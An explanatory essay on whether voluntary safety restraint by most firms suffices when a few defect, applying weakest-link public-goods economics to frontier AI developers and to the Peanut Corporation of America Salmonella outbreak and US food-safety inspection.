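# Can voluntary restraint by AI companies be enough when a few ignore safety norms?

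## Why restraint by most firms may not be enough

A firm practises voluntary restraint when it takes on a safety burden that no law requires. A food producer may test more of its output than it has to. An AI company may block its models from answering certain questions about viruses, even though this costs money and annoys some paying customers. When an industry writes such safety rules and applies them to itself, with or without penalties, it practises self-regulation. Firms can usually agree on these rules faster than a legislature can pass a law, and they tend to know more about their own processes than an inspector does. But a firm can decline to take part, or take part and later stop.

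The question became practical for AI around 2023, when frontier developers (the companies that train models among the most capable of their time) began to publish promises about testing and safeguards. Some have since weakened those promises, and other developers never made any.

Safety in a dangerous industry is in part a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Every firm gains when no disaster happens, because a disaster frightens customers and leads to hurried laws, but each firm would rather that the others bore the expense. A firm that gains from the others' restraint without sharing the expense is a free rider. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that self-interested people will not pay for something their whole group wants unless the group is quite small, or unless something compels or separately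 rewards them. If he is right, the outcome depends less on the sincerity of most firms than on the firms with the weakest reasons to be careful, and those firms may profit more the more careful the others are. The careful majority can lose business and still share the blame for a disaster it did nothing to cause.

Lost business, the disaster itself and the blame come about in different ways, although people who make the argument often run them together.

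A firm that stays outside a safety scheme can cause a disaster without free riding on the firms inside it. It keeps making what it made before, and would be just as dangerous if it had no careful competitors. Economists call a cost that a firm's activity puts on outsiders a negative externality. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, includes externalities among its reasons not to rely on self-regulation, and adds that some of the costs might exceed what a developer could pay in compensation.

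The lost business can lead to competitive erosion, in which careful firms loosen their rules because careless rivals gain from not having them. A developer that skips a month of testing can release a month earlier. It has that lead only because the others test, so it is a free rider in the strict sense. The engineering professor Philippe Fauchet (2026) wrote in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes failing to contribute to a resource from failing to hold back from using it. A careless AI developer can do both, by using safety methods that rivals paid to develop and by serving the customers those rivals turned away.

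The blame spreads because customers and legislators often cannot tell one firm from another. Careful firms build trust in the industry, a careless firm benefits from that trust, and an accident at the careless firm destroys it for everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI: "The carelessness of one AI developer could devastate the entire industry." Because competitors would bear most of that loss, the paper expects self-interested developers to take much less care than would be efficient. It warns that an AI accident like the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, might bring on an "AI winter", a long period of low confidence and investment. The paper therefore suggests that compulsory insurance could raise developers' profits as well as the public's welfare.

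These mechanisms call for different remedies. Only measures that reach non-complying firms can reduce the harm those firms cause. If the worry is that competition will erode other firms' safety standards, it may be enough to bind only the firms that compete closely with one another, leaving out tiny ones. A shared reputation gives careful firms a selfish reason to police careless ones, so it can be an argument for self-regulation as well as against it.

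### When one careless firm is enough

How much damage a few firms can do depends on how all the firms' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the theory of public goods had traditionally assumed that individual contributions are simply added together, but that they could combine in other ways. Air pollution is roughly additive. If 18 of 20 equal polluters stop emitting smoke, the total falls by 90%, and the other two can do only their own share of the damage.

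Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote it as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X is the amount of the good that the whole community enjoys. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* retells his standard example, an island that dykes protect from the sea. The water comes in over the lowest dyke, so the average height is irrelevant. (Hirshleifer's third rule, best-shot, makes the largest contribution decisive, as when many laboratories look for a vaccine and only one has to find it.)

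A weakest-link harm is one that a single careless firm can cause, however careful the rest are. Coverage, the share of firms or output that a scheme or law binds, therefore matters more for some harms than for others. A scheme that covers 90% of equal polluters can deliver about 90% of the benefit, but if 90% of the islanders raise their dykes, the island still floods as before because water comes in over the dykes that were not raised.

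Hirshleifer himself was more optimistic. He found that people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added up. An islander who neglects his dyke floods his own fields, so he cannot free ride on his neighbours. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who chose their contributions one after another. The results strongly confirmed their prediction that free riding would be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best-shot.

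That comfort depends on everyone caring about the outcome to a similar degree, as economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows. The paper models computer systems whose reliability depends on the effort of many people. Person i receives a value vᵢ if the system works and bears a cost cᵢ for each unit of effort. The probability P that the system works rises with effort x, but with diminishing returns. When people choose their effort independently, each is willing to add effort until vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ, where the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. In a weakest-link system, reliability depends on the lowest effort in the group, so nobody gains by exceeding it. The person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the reliability of the whole system.

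If everyone is identical, this voluntary outcome is also the best one for the group, whatever its size. If people value the system equally but differ in their costs, the voluntary outcome depends on the highest cost among them, while the best outcome depends on the average. Each additional person makes it more likely that someone has an unusually high cost, so Varian concluded that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join.

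In real industries, firms differ in how seriously they take a danger, which puts them in Varian's troublesome case. His vᵢ also covers only what the system is worth to the people who run it. A disaster in food or AI would largely harm outsiders, so even identical firms would do too little to prevent one.

### A worked example

Suppose an industry has 20 firms. Eighteen are careful, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The other two are careless, and each has a 5% chance. If the firms' accidents are independent, the probability that no firm causes a disaster that year is 0.999¹⁸ × 0.95², or about 88.6%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 11.4%.

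| Behaviour of the 20 firms | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| All 20 careless | 64% |
| 18 careful, 2 careless | 11.4% |
| The same, but the 18 halve their risk to 0.05% | 10.6% |
| The same, but the 18 cut their risk to zero | 9.8% |
| 19 careful, 1 careless | 6.8% |
| All 20 careful | 2.0% |

Restraint by the 18 careful firms removes most of the risk, but further restraint by them would remove very little of what remains. Even if they became perfectly safe, the industry would still face a yearly risk of almost 10%. Persuading one of the two careless firms to adopt the same restraint would reduce the risk more than five times as much as halving the risk at all 18 careful firms.

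Strictly, this example lies between addition and the weakest link, because each careful firm's effort still reduces the risk. It moves towards the weakest link as the careless firms become more dangerous. If those two each have a 50% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the 18 careful firms can only reduce the total yearly risk from near certainty to about 75%.

Competition can also erode restraint among the careful firms. If the 18 relax under pressure until each has a 1% chance of disaster, the yearly risk rises from 11.4% to about 25%, even though the two careless firms have not changed.

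The numbers in the table are invented, and treating firms' failures as independent is a strong assumption. Firms that copy one another's methods may fail together. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year would then be lower than the table shows, but several could happen at once.

### Who makes the argument about AI

In March 2023 thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik replied that nothing could enforce such a pause. He compared AI to a city subway that everyone wants but each rider would prefer not to pay for. Companies that ignored a pause would be free riders, getting ahead of those that observed it and later benefiting from the safer technology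 that the others' caution had produced. He wanted federal oversight with the power to fine companies or shut down experiments, but thought even this would fall short unless other countries took part, since developers in China or Japan could free ride on American rules.

Juvshik's case relies on analogies with the subway and the Paris climate agreement, which the United Nations cannot enforce. He had no example of an AI company profiting from another's pause, because no company had paused. The subway analogy also fits poorly because AI companies charge for access. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a narrower comparison, in which the public good is the safety of AI systems and developers have an incentive to skimp on it to win market share.

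The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 5 February 2024 that without regulation, well-meaning corporations are "forced to do as bad as the worst guy in the class", according to the committee's *Evidence Number 108* (2024). The committee was studying Bill C-27, which included a proposed law on AI. Earlier in the meeting, the MP Jean-Denis Garon had asked whether self-regulation invites illicit actors to free-ride on everyone else. Bengio thought self-regulation could be a good intermediate step because companies can put it in place quickly, but he expected bad actors and an incentive to cut corners unless the same mandatory rules applied to all.

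This is the extreme form of competitive erosion. Bengio gave the committee no example of a company whose safety standards had fallen that far. How far they fall matters because, in the 20-firm example, a rise in risk from 0.1% to 1% at the 18 careful firms is harmful but still leaves them far safer than the other two.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described classifiers, separate filters that his company runs alongside its Claude models to detect and block output related to biological weapons. On some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of inference, the computing needed to answer users. Some competitors run classifiers too, but others do not, and Amodei wrote that nothing requires any company to keep them. He feared "a prisoner's dilemma where companies can defect and lower their costs by removing classifiers".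 In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had.

In Amodei's example, a company that drops its classifier saves money at the expense of those that keep theirs, and it also creates a route to a biological weapon that no other company's classifier can block. He made the weakest-link point directly when he wrote about models that might act against human wishes, saying that among AI companies "the worst ones can still be a danger to everyone". He also noted that many companies do not believe in that danger. In Varian's model, those companies would have the lowest benefit from being careful, so their level of care would determine everyone's safety.

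His account deserves some caution. He worried about a mass removal of classifiers but did not report that one had happened. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its rivals had to bear the same expense. However, he wanted lawmakers to start modestly, with rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and he warned that heavier regulation can waste effort, provoke a backlash and coerce people whose doubts may turn out to be right.

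### How the few might be disciplined without new law

The opposing view is that customers, courts and firms' own interests already discourage carelessness. A bank or hospital may avoid an AI supplier with a bad safety record, which would help safer firms win business. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* concedes that careful developers fall behind only if customers do not respond much to safety, and calls for more research on whether they do. Courts can act under existing liability law. Varian found that strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, is not adequate in general in weakest-link cases. A negligence rule, under which firms pay only if their care falls below a standard set by the court, works better because the standard gives them all a level to settle on. Rivals may also restrain one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing AI firms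 whose profits a disaster would end for good, and explores when they hold back without any outside authority. Olson's exception for small groups also supports this view, since few companies can afford to train frontier models.

How far this goes depends on whether the careless firm bears the harm it causes and whether others can see that harm coming. A developer that could never pay for all the damage it might do has little reason to fear the full cost. Restraint is also easier to sustain between two firms that both fear a disaster than in an industry where some firms don't believe one will happen. Customers mostly have to judge firms by their past behaviour. Each careless firm in the example above has about a 60% chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years, and if it does, its accident record over that time will look the same as a careful firm's. An auditor or insurer who inspects the firms'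 processes could tell them apart much sooner, provided that the careless firm allows the inspection.

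## Peanut Corporation of America: one small firm and a national recall

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) let private auditors, state officials and a prospective customer's staff inspect its plants in the years before one of them, in Blakely, Georgia, caused a nationwide outbreak of Salmonella, a bacterium that occasionally kills people.

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) was small relative to the damage it caused. In 2007 it had about 90 employees and $25 million in sales. *Peanut Outlook* (Wittenberger and Dohlman, 2010), written for the US Department of Agriculture, put its share of the national peanut supply at under 2%. Claims Journal's *U.S. Peanut Growers Reeling From Salmonella Woes, Recalls* (2009) gives a figure of no more than 2.5% of the peanuts processed. PCA sold peanut butter in bulk to nursing homes and cafeterias, and peanut paste, sometimes by the tanker truck, to companies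 that made crackers, cookies and ice cream. Shoppers who ate its peanuts usually saw another company's name on the packet.

### Shipping over positive tests

Roasting should kill Salmonella, but bacteria that get into peanut butter after roasting can survive there indefinitely. A processor therefore has to keep the roasted product clean and test it for contamination. PCA did test its product, but Stephen Sundlof (2009), then head of food safety at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a House subcommittee that the company had sold some product in 2007 and 2008 after it tested positive for Salmonella. PCA had not disclosed those test records to FDA or state inspectors on earlier routine visits.

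Food buyers commonly ask for a certificate of analysis, which summarizes a shipment's laboratory results. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, PCA's president Stewart Parnell, his brother Michael and two colleagues fabricated certificates for customers. Some described food as free of pathogens when nobody had tested it or when tests had found pathogens. Parnell once learned that a shipment was waiting for its Salmonella results and e-mailed back "Just ship it", according to KQED's *Peanut Exec Gets 28 Years in Prison for Deadly Salmonella Outbreak*.

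### Tracing the illnesses

On 10 November 2008, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, noticed 13 Salmonella samples from 12 states with the same unusual DNA fingerprint. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Infections Associated with Peanut Butter* (2009) reports that 86% of the first patients interviewed had probably eaten chicken in the week before they fell ill, about the same as the 85% in the general population. But 77% had probably eaten peanut butter, compared with 59%, which made peanut butter the better lead.

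The breakthrough came in Minnesota, where several patients lived or ate at the same three places, two care homes and an elementary school. Menus and invoices showed only one food in common, King Nut creamy peanut butter. A state laboratory then found the outbreak strain in an opened tub, and Connecticut officials found it in a sealed one, so the contamination had happened before the tub left the factory. PCA made all King Nut peanut butter at its Blakely plant. FDA inspectors arrived at the plant on 9 January 2009, and it stopped making peanut butter and paste that day, 60 days after the first alert.

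Many patients had never eaten King Nut. CDC and state officials compared 93 of them with 399 healthy people and found that 73% of the patients had recently eaten packaged peanut butter crackers, against 17% of the healthy group. Two brands stood out, Austin and Keebler, which Kellogg made with PCA's peanut paste.

The recall began on 10 January with some lots of King Nut. By 28 January it covered everything the Blakely plant had made since the start of 2007. These steps were voluntary, because FDA had no power to order a food recall. Texas had that power, and on 12 February it ordered PCA to recall everything made since January 2007 at a second plant, in Plainview. PCA filed for bankruptcy the next day.

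CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009) gives a final count of 714 confirmed cases in 46 states. Half of the patients were 16 or younger, and CDC wrote that infection "may have contributed to" nine deaths. Most people with Salmonella are never tested, so the real number of cases was much larger. Marler (2011), in *Salmonella Typhimurium Infections Associated with Peanut Products*, used a multiplier from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to estimate about 11,400 cases, while the Department of Justice cited a CDC projection of more than 22,000. According to Food Safety News' *2009 Peanut Butter Outbreak*, 361 companies recalled 3,913 products. Wittenberger and Dohlman counted a similar number of products but "over 200" companies.

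### One supplier, hundreds of customers

PCA sold potentially contaminated products directly to more than 300 firms, many of which resold them or used them as ingredients. The safety of a manufactured food follows something close to Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, in which the least safe ingredient determines the safety of the whole. A baker who handles the flour perfectly can still sell a dangerous cracker, because Salmonella in peanut butter can survive 50 minutes at 90°C and some later processing may not be hot enough to kill it.

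Buyers could protect themselves by auditing PCA, and Nestlé did. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) covers a March 2009 House hearing at which Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, described the audits. Nestlé's own staff visited Blakely in 2002 and Plainview in 2006, found insects, rodent droppings and no plan for dealing with Salmonella, and turned PCA down as a supplier. This is the kind of pressure from buyers that opponents of regulation hope for, and it protected Nestlé's customers. But Nestlé's refusal did not warn other buyers, and PCA went on selling to firms that had looked less closely.

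Kellogg was one of them. Its chief executive, David Mackay, told the hearing that the company had relied on outside audits, suppliers' certificates, and its own ingredient tests and risk assessments. PCA hired the auditor and wrote the certificates, so those two checks could fail together.

### What it cost companies that had done nothing wrong

The head of the Texas peanut producers' board told reporters in February 2009, "They've tainted our entire industry." She had reason to worry, because on 17 January, before officials knew which products contained PCA's peanuts, CDC had advised people to postpone eating anything containing peanut butter until they could find out whether it was affected. The agency added that the major brands of jarred peanut butter did not appear to be involved.

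The measured damage to the peanut trade was smaller and briefer than she feared. Wittenberger and Dohlman found that shoppers' purchases of peanut butter fell by double-digit percentages in January 2009 from a year earlier, but had passed the previous year's level by April. Over the marketing year that ended in July, the volume of peanuts processed rose 1.5%. Processing for peanut butter rose 9%, possibly because the big brands were not part of the recall, while processing for snack peanuts fell 14%. Sales might have grown faster without the outbreak, since peanut butter is cheap and the country was in a recession.

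Farmers did have a bad year, but PCA was not the only cause. Flynn (2009) reports in *The Deadly Salmonella Outbreak* that growers were getting over $100 a ton less than the roughly $500 they had received a year earlier, and that Texas had cut its planting from 257,000 acres to 160,000. Farmers had harvested a record crop in 2008, about a billion pounds more than buyers wanted, and Wittenberger and Dohlman attributed the lower prices and planting mainly to that surplus.

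The companies that used PCA's ingredients bore most of the direct cost. At sentencing, the judge held Stewart Parnell accountable for $100 million to $200 million in losses to PCA's corporate customers, several times the company's annual sales. Food Safety News' *Meaningful Outbreak 5* gives loss estimates of well over $1 billion. Farmers' entire record peanut crop of 2008 was worth $1.2 billion at farm prices, so they cannot have borne most of a loss that size.

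The careless firm therefore brought blame on its industry, but only briefly. Public tracing probably helped, because officials could tell shoppers which products were safe. Similarly, when investigators traced Salmonella to the plant that made Peter Pan peanut butter in 2007, shoppers could recognise the bad jars by brand and serial number. Peanut processing rose for several months afterwards as producers replaced the destroyed stock. By contrast, Wittenberger and Dohlman noted that spending on bagged spinach was depressed for over a year after a 2006 outbreak.

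### Why the private checks missed it

A third-party audit is a check by an outside body, often one that the inspected firm chooses and pays for. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, a large food-safety auditing firm, inspected the Blakely plant and rated it "SUPERIOR". Powell, Erdozain and colleagues (2013) report in *Audits and inspections are never enough* that PCA knew in advance when the auditors were coming. The auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry Salmonella. State inspectors also found only minor problems.

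| Who inspected | Plant and date | Who chose the inspector | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nestlé's auditors | Blakely, 2002 | A possible buyer | No plan for Salmonella, insects, rodent droppings |
| Nestlé's auditors | Plainview, 2006 | A possible buyer | Similar problems |
| AIB auditor | Blakely, March 2008 | PCA | "SUPERIOR" |
| State inspectors | Blakely, before the outbreak | The state | Minor problems only |
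| FDA investigators | Blakely, January 2009 | The federal government | Salmonella in the plant, poor controls, records of positive tests |

HeraldNet's *Food industry safety inspections challenged* (2009) reported that a member of Congress at the March hearing called it "an obvious and inherent conflict of interest" for an auditor to work for the supplier it audits. An auditor who fails a client may lose that client. Powell and colleagues add that suppliers often choose the cheapest quote, which tends to include the least time in the plant.

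The table fits that explanation, since the auditors who worked for a buyer found much worse conditions than the one who worked for PCA. But Nestlé's visit to Blakely came six years before AIB's, and conditions could have changed in between. State inspectors had no commercial tie to PCA and also missed the problems. Ignorance about peanuts, advance notice and hidden records would have misled even an auditor with no conflict of interest.

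Buyers also ignored warnings they already had. Representative Henry Waxman said an earlier third-party audit had found no critical control points at Blakely, meaning PCA had not identified any steps in its process for stopping a hazard. He told the executives that this amounted to a warning that PCA had no plan to kill Salmonella.

Jensen Farms, the Colorado grower whose cantaloupes caused a deadly outbreak of the bacterium Listeria in 2011, had also received a high score from a private auditor shortly before. Powell and colleagues note that research on cantaloupes had focused on Salmonella and that the industry's standards may have been too weak on Listeria. Even an honest auditor who checks every item on a list will miss a hazard that the list does not cover.

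They argue more broadly that an audit samples a tiny part of a plant's working time, that auditors cannot demand records or close a plant, and that nobody has to tell regulators about a failure. They knew of no study that compared audit scores with later outbreaks. The nearest evidence was an analysis of more than 160,000 government restaurant inspections in Tennessee, which found no difference in scores between restaurants associated with outbreaks and the rest. They also concede that most commercial food businesses undergo an audit or inspection, so most firms behind outbreaks will have passed one even if audits prevent a great deal of illness. This weakens any list of audited firms that later caused outbreaks as evidence against audits.

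The president of AIB International defended private audits in Quality Assurance Magazine. He wrote that more than 400,000 facilities in the United States and abroad supply the American market, and that the government could not afford to visit them all every year. FDA inspectors often left more than five years between visits, while most plants saw a private auditor at least annually. He said buyers should combine audits with laboratory reports and their own tests. His firm sells audits and had been badly embarrassed, but his point about scale is hard to dismiss. His remedy would have worked poorly against PCA, however, because PCA's forgeries included laboratory reports.

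Powell and colleagues also wanted to keep audits. They recommended unannounced visits, microbial testing and audits by the buyers themselves. The summary of their paper on NC State's *Experts* adds that buyers should pass combined audit results to regulators.

### A failure of enforcement as well

Selling contaminated food and defrauding customers were already crimes, and state and federal inspectors had visited PCA. Since binding rules failed here, the case is poor evidence that they would succeed where voluntary ones fail.

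Those rules had large gaps, and even existing requirements went unenforced. PCA had not registered its Plainview plant with the state. According to Wittenberger and Dohlman, FDA had about 2,700 food inspection staff for roughly 44,000 manufacturers. Sundlof asked Congress for the power to require preventive controls (safety steps built into production) for high-risk foods, and better access to company records during routine inspections. Congress granted much of this in the Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in 2011.

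Some of the careful firms wanted more regulation. Mackay asked at the hearing, "How do you manage for someone who would put consumers at risk?" Kellogg proposed that every food company have a safety plan reviewed by FDA, and that FDA inspect producers of high-risk foods every year. Mackay argued that one inspection everybody could trust would be better than having each buyer duplicate the work. This would also have moved some of Kellogg's costs to the taxpayer.

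The evidence on PCA shows no sign that competition weakened safety at rival processors. Not all the dangerous firms were small or indifferent to safety. ConAgra, a large company with a famous brand to protect, made the contaminated Peter Pan peanut butter. Maple Leaf Foods, a Canadian meat company, ran more than 3,000 environmental tests a year at a plant whose deli meats caused 22 deaths from Listeria in 2008. Some tests had found Listeria, but the company did not work out why it kept coming back.

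### What the prison sentences could deter

In September 2015 a federal judge sentenced Stewart Parnell to 28 years in prison, his brother Michael to 20, and Mary Wilkerson, the Blakely plant's former quality assurance manager, to five. A jury had convicted the brothers of conspiracy, fraud and selling misbranded food, and Stewart Parnell and Wilkerson of obstructing justice. McKenna (2015), in *Peanut Poison Case Warns Food Companies to Take Salmonella Seriously*, called Stewart Parnell's sentence by far the harshest in any food safety case. Marler, a food-safety lawyer, told KQED that the case had put "a very big chill in the boardrooms of corporate America".

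That is one lawyer's impression, but it is plausible. An owner may lose little more than his investment when his company goes bankrupt, but he has to serve a prison term himself. The threat of prison should matter most to an executive who has a positive test result and is deciding whether to ship.

The threat of punishment matters less to someone who does not know of the danger or does not expect to be traced. Investigators traced the outbreak to PCA through a rare DNA fingerprint and a brand of peanut butter shared by three Minnesota institutions, and they might not have solved a smaller or more scattered outbreak. *Salmonella Bredeney Infections Linked to a Brand of Peanut Butter* (MacDonald, Julian and colleagues, 2013) reports that peanut products from another company, Sunland, caused 41 cases of Salmonella in 2012, more than three years after PCA collapsed under criminal investigation.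 The Parnells had not yet been tried, so the Sunland outbreak cannot show whether their sentences deterred anyone, but PCA's public ruin had not been enough to keep contaminated peanut butter off the market.

PCA's own laboratory records were central to the case against it. Heavy punishment for shipping food after a positive test could lead managers who fear prison to clean their plants, but it could also lead them to test less so that they have no bad results to hide.

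## How US food law deals with contamination that is rare

Contamination usually affects so few products that most tests find nothing. Testing everybody's food would therefore be an unreliable way to catch careless firms, although PCA's own tests did find Salmonella more than once. For this reason, American food law relies mainly on rules about how firms make food, and backs those rules with inspections, outbreak tracing and punishment.

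### Why product tests miss rare contamination

Suppose a share p of the units in a batch carries a dangerous bacterium, and an inspector picks n units at random. Each unit is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspector therefore catches the contamination with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In 2007, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which regulates meat and poultry for the US Department of Agriculture, began testing beef trim, the scraps of meat and fat that processors grind into hamburger. Under its N60 sampling method, an inspector cut 60 thin slices from a lot, which typically weighed up to 10,000 pounds, and a laboratory tested them together for E. coli O157:H7, a strain that can kill young children.

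| Share of units contaminated | Chance that 60 samples catch it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1.5% | 60% | 199 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

An inspector took about an hour to collect 60 slices, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *FSIS Sampling Protocol for Testing Beef Trim for E. coli O157:H7* (2011). At that speed, collecting 2,995 slices from a single lot would take about 50 hours.

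Even the figures in the table are optimistic because, as Food Safety Magazine points out, they assume random samples and an evenly spread contaminant. An inspector who can reach only the top of a 2,000-pound bin will miss the bacteria from a dirty carcass at the bottom. FSIS also tested very few lots. Processors used nearly 4 billion pounds of trim a year, or about 400,000 lots of 10,000 pounds, and the agency analysed 2,728 samples in 2009.

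FSIS replied that it had never meant the tests to certify individual lots, only to check that a plant's carcass washes and steam cabinets worked and to remind plants that they were being watched. This argument has some merit, because repeated tests are more likely to find contamination. If every lot from a plant is 1% contaminated, ten tested lots will produce at least one positive result 99.8% of the time. But FSIS sampled some smaller plants as little as once a quarter. If only one lot in ten is contaminated at that level, four tests a year have about a 17% chance of finding any contamination. The Inspector General concluded that N60 was "not especially useful" for verifying a plant's controls.

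The same auditors noticed that as plants get better at keeping bacteria off the meat, each test becomes less likely to find what remains. They thought the regulator might eventually do more good by studying plants' controls than by testing meat. FSIS (2020) has since told its inspectors to sample trim with a cloth instead of cutting 60 slices. A cloth touches more of the surface, but most of the meat still goes untested.

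### Rules about the process

A food manufacturer can control a hazard without ever detecting it. In a method called hazard analysis, the manufacturer first identifies what could go wrong at each step. In making peanut butter, for example, the raw nuts could carry Salmonella. The manufacturer then picks a step that removes the hazard, here roasting, and sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature for a minimum time. Workers record the temperature and hold back any batch that falls short. They also keep raw nuts away from roasted ones and check from time to time that the whole system works.

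The roaster's thermometer reading applies to the whole batch, so it is as useful when one nut in a million carries Salmonella as when one in twenty does. An inspector can also see on a single visit that a plant has no plan, no limits or no records. The rules thus let inspectors look for missing controls, which are common enough to find, instead of contamination, which they would almost never witness. One of PCA's auditors had found no critical control points at Blakely, but the company could keep operating. Today, a peanut processor of that size without such controls would be breaking the law.

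In 1996, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to analyze hazards. Three years earlier, undercooked hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants had infected hundreds of people and killed four children. Plants must verify that their hazard controls work, by testing or other means, and inspectors review any test results at least weekly. A plant that tests less to avoid bad results therefore still needs other evidence that its controls work.

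Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 after outbreaks that included PCA's. The Act extended the approach to most of the food that FDA oversees. *Food Safety* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the nine rules that FDA wrote under the Act. The central rule requires a written food safety plan with preventive controls. Others cover transport, deliberate tampering, and fruit and vegetable farms. Some of those farms already followed standards written by their own industry.

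These duties bind firms whether or not they belong to a trade association or care about safety. FDA can apply them only if it knows that a firm exists. A 2002 bioterrorism law requires businesses that make, pack or store food for the American market to register with the agency, but exempts farms, restaurants and shops. The 2011 Act allowed FDA to suspend a plant's registration when its food has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm, and the plant cannot legally sell food while suspended. FDA first used this power in November 2012 against Sunland, the peanut company behind that year's Salmonella outbreak.

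Foreign plants are harder for FDA to oversee, so the Act requires American importers to verify that their suppliers meet US safety standards. FDA can also stop goods at the border without examining them. It did so in May 2026 with oil from CABIO Biotech, a Chinese company, after a toxin in this kind of oil had led to recalls around the world. The oil is used in infant formula.

### Choosing which plants to visit

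GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, counted about 75,000 domestic facilities. The Act requires FDA to inspect the high-risk ones, about 17,000, at least every three years and the rest at least every five. FDA judges a facility's risk by the type of food it handles and its record of violations, recalls and outbreaks. FDA's inspectors arrive at domestic plants unannounced, unlike the auditors who gave PCA notice.

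Inspectors can find more contamination with limited resources by concentrating on risky plants. Berg-Devney (2012), in *Redesign of FSIS Sampling Methodologies To Improve Detection of E. coli O157:H7*, studied beef-trim tests from 2007 to mid-2011, of which 0.60% were positive. Tests from May to October were 3.8 times as likely to find the bacterium as tests in the rest of the year, and follow-up tests at a plant that had just had a positive were 6.6 times as likely to find it as routine ones. She calculated that FSIS could double its chance of finding the bacterium by testing more in summer and more often at plants in the size groups with the worst results.

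She also found that a plant's record of breaking health-related rules did not predict whether its meat would test positive. This raises doubts about a system that treats rule-breaking as a sign of danger. However, routine trim testing had produced only 31 positives, so she could have detected only a strong relationship.

### What it takes to deter a careless firm

Suppose a firm saves $500,000 a year by cutting a corner. Each year it has a 20% chance of being inspected, as it would on a five-year cycle, and an inspection finds the fault half the time, so its chance of getting caught is 10% a year. If the firm cares only about money, it will cut the corner unless the penalty exceeds $500,000 ÷ 0.10, or $5 million.

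Fewer inspections raise that figure quickly. In fiscal year 2021, during the pandemic, FDA failed to visit about 74% of the lower-risk facilities due for inspection. FDA inspects foreign plants even less often. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026) found that about 47,000 foreign manufacturers accounted for 90% of non-meat food shipments, and that FDA had inspected 4.5% of them since 2023, or roughly 1.3% a year.

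| Plant | Yearly chance of a visit | Chance that FDA finds the fault | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, on a three-year cycle | 33% | 17% | $3 million |
| Lower-risk, on a five-year cycle | 20% | 10% | $5 million |
| Lower-risk, at the 2021 rate of missed visits | 5% | 2.6% | $19 million |
| Large foreign supplier, at the rate since 2023 | 1.3% | 0.6% | Nearly $80 million |

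An ordinary inspection almost never leads to a penalty of this size. FDA usually asks the plant to correct the fault, and in the last decade only about 2% of its visits to foreign firms found violations serious enough for enforcement action. The large payments have come after outbreaks, as when ConAgra agreed in 2015 to pay $11.2 million over contaminated Peter Pan peanut butter.

Much of the deterrence therefore comes from the threat of being traced after an outbreak, and tracing technology has improved. Laboratories now sequence the whole genomes of bacteria from patients and compare them with those of bacteria from food and factories. A close match suggests a shared source even when the patients live far apart or fell ill years apart. In 2015, after routine sampling in South Carolina found Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream, CDC connected the brand to illnesses going back to 2010. Blue Bell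 later paid more than $17 million.

Tracing outbreaks to their source deters rich firms more than poor ones. Suppose cutting a corner saves a firm $500,000 a year but carries a 3% yearly chance of an outbreak that investigators trace to the firm. If fines, lawsuits and lost sales would cost it $50 million, its expected loss is $1.5 million a year, three times the saving. A firm worth only $5 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $150,000 a year, which is less than the saving.

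For such firms, the power to close the plant or prosecute its managers matters more than a fine. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a manager meant any harm. In 1971 FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA wrote to the company's president, John Park, but inspectors still found contaminated food there in 1972. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had only to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

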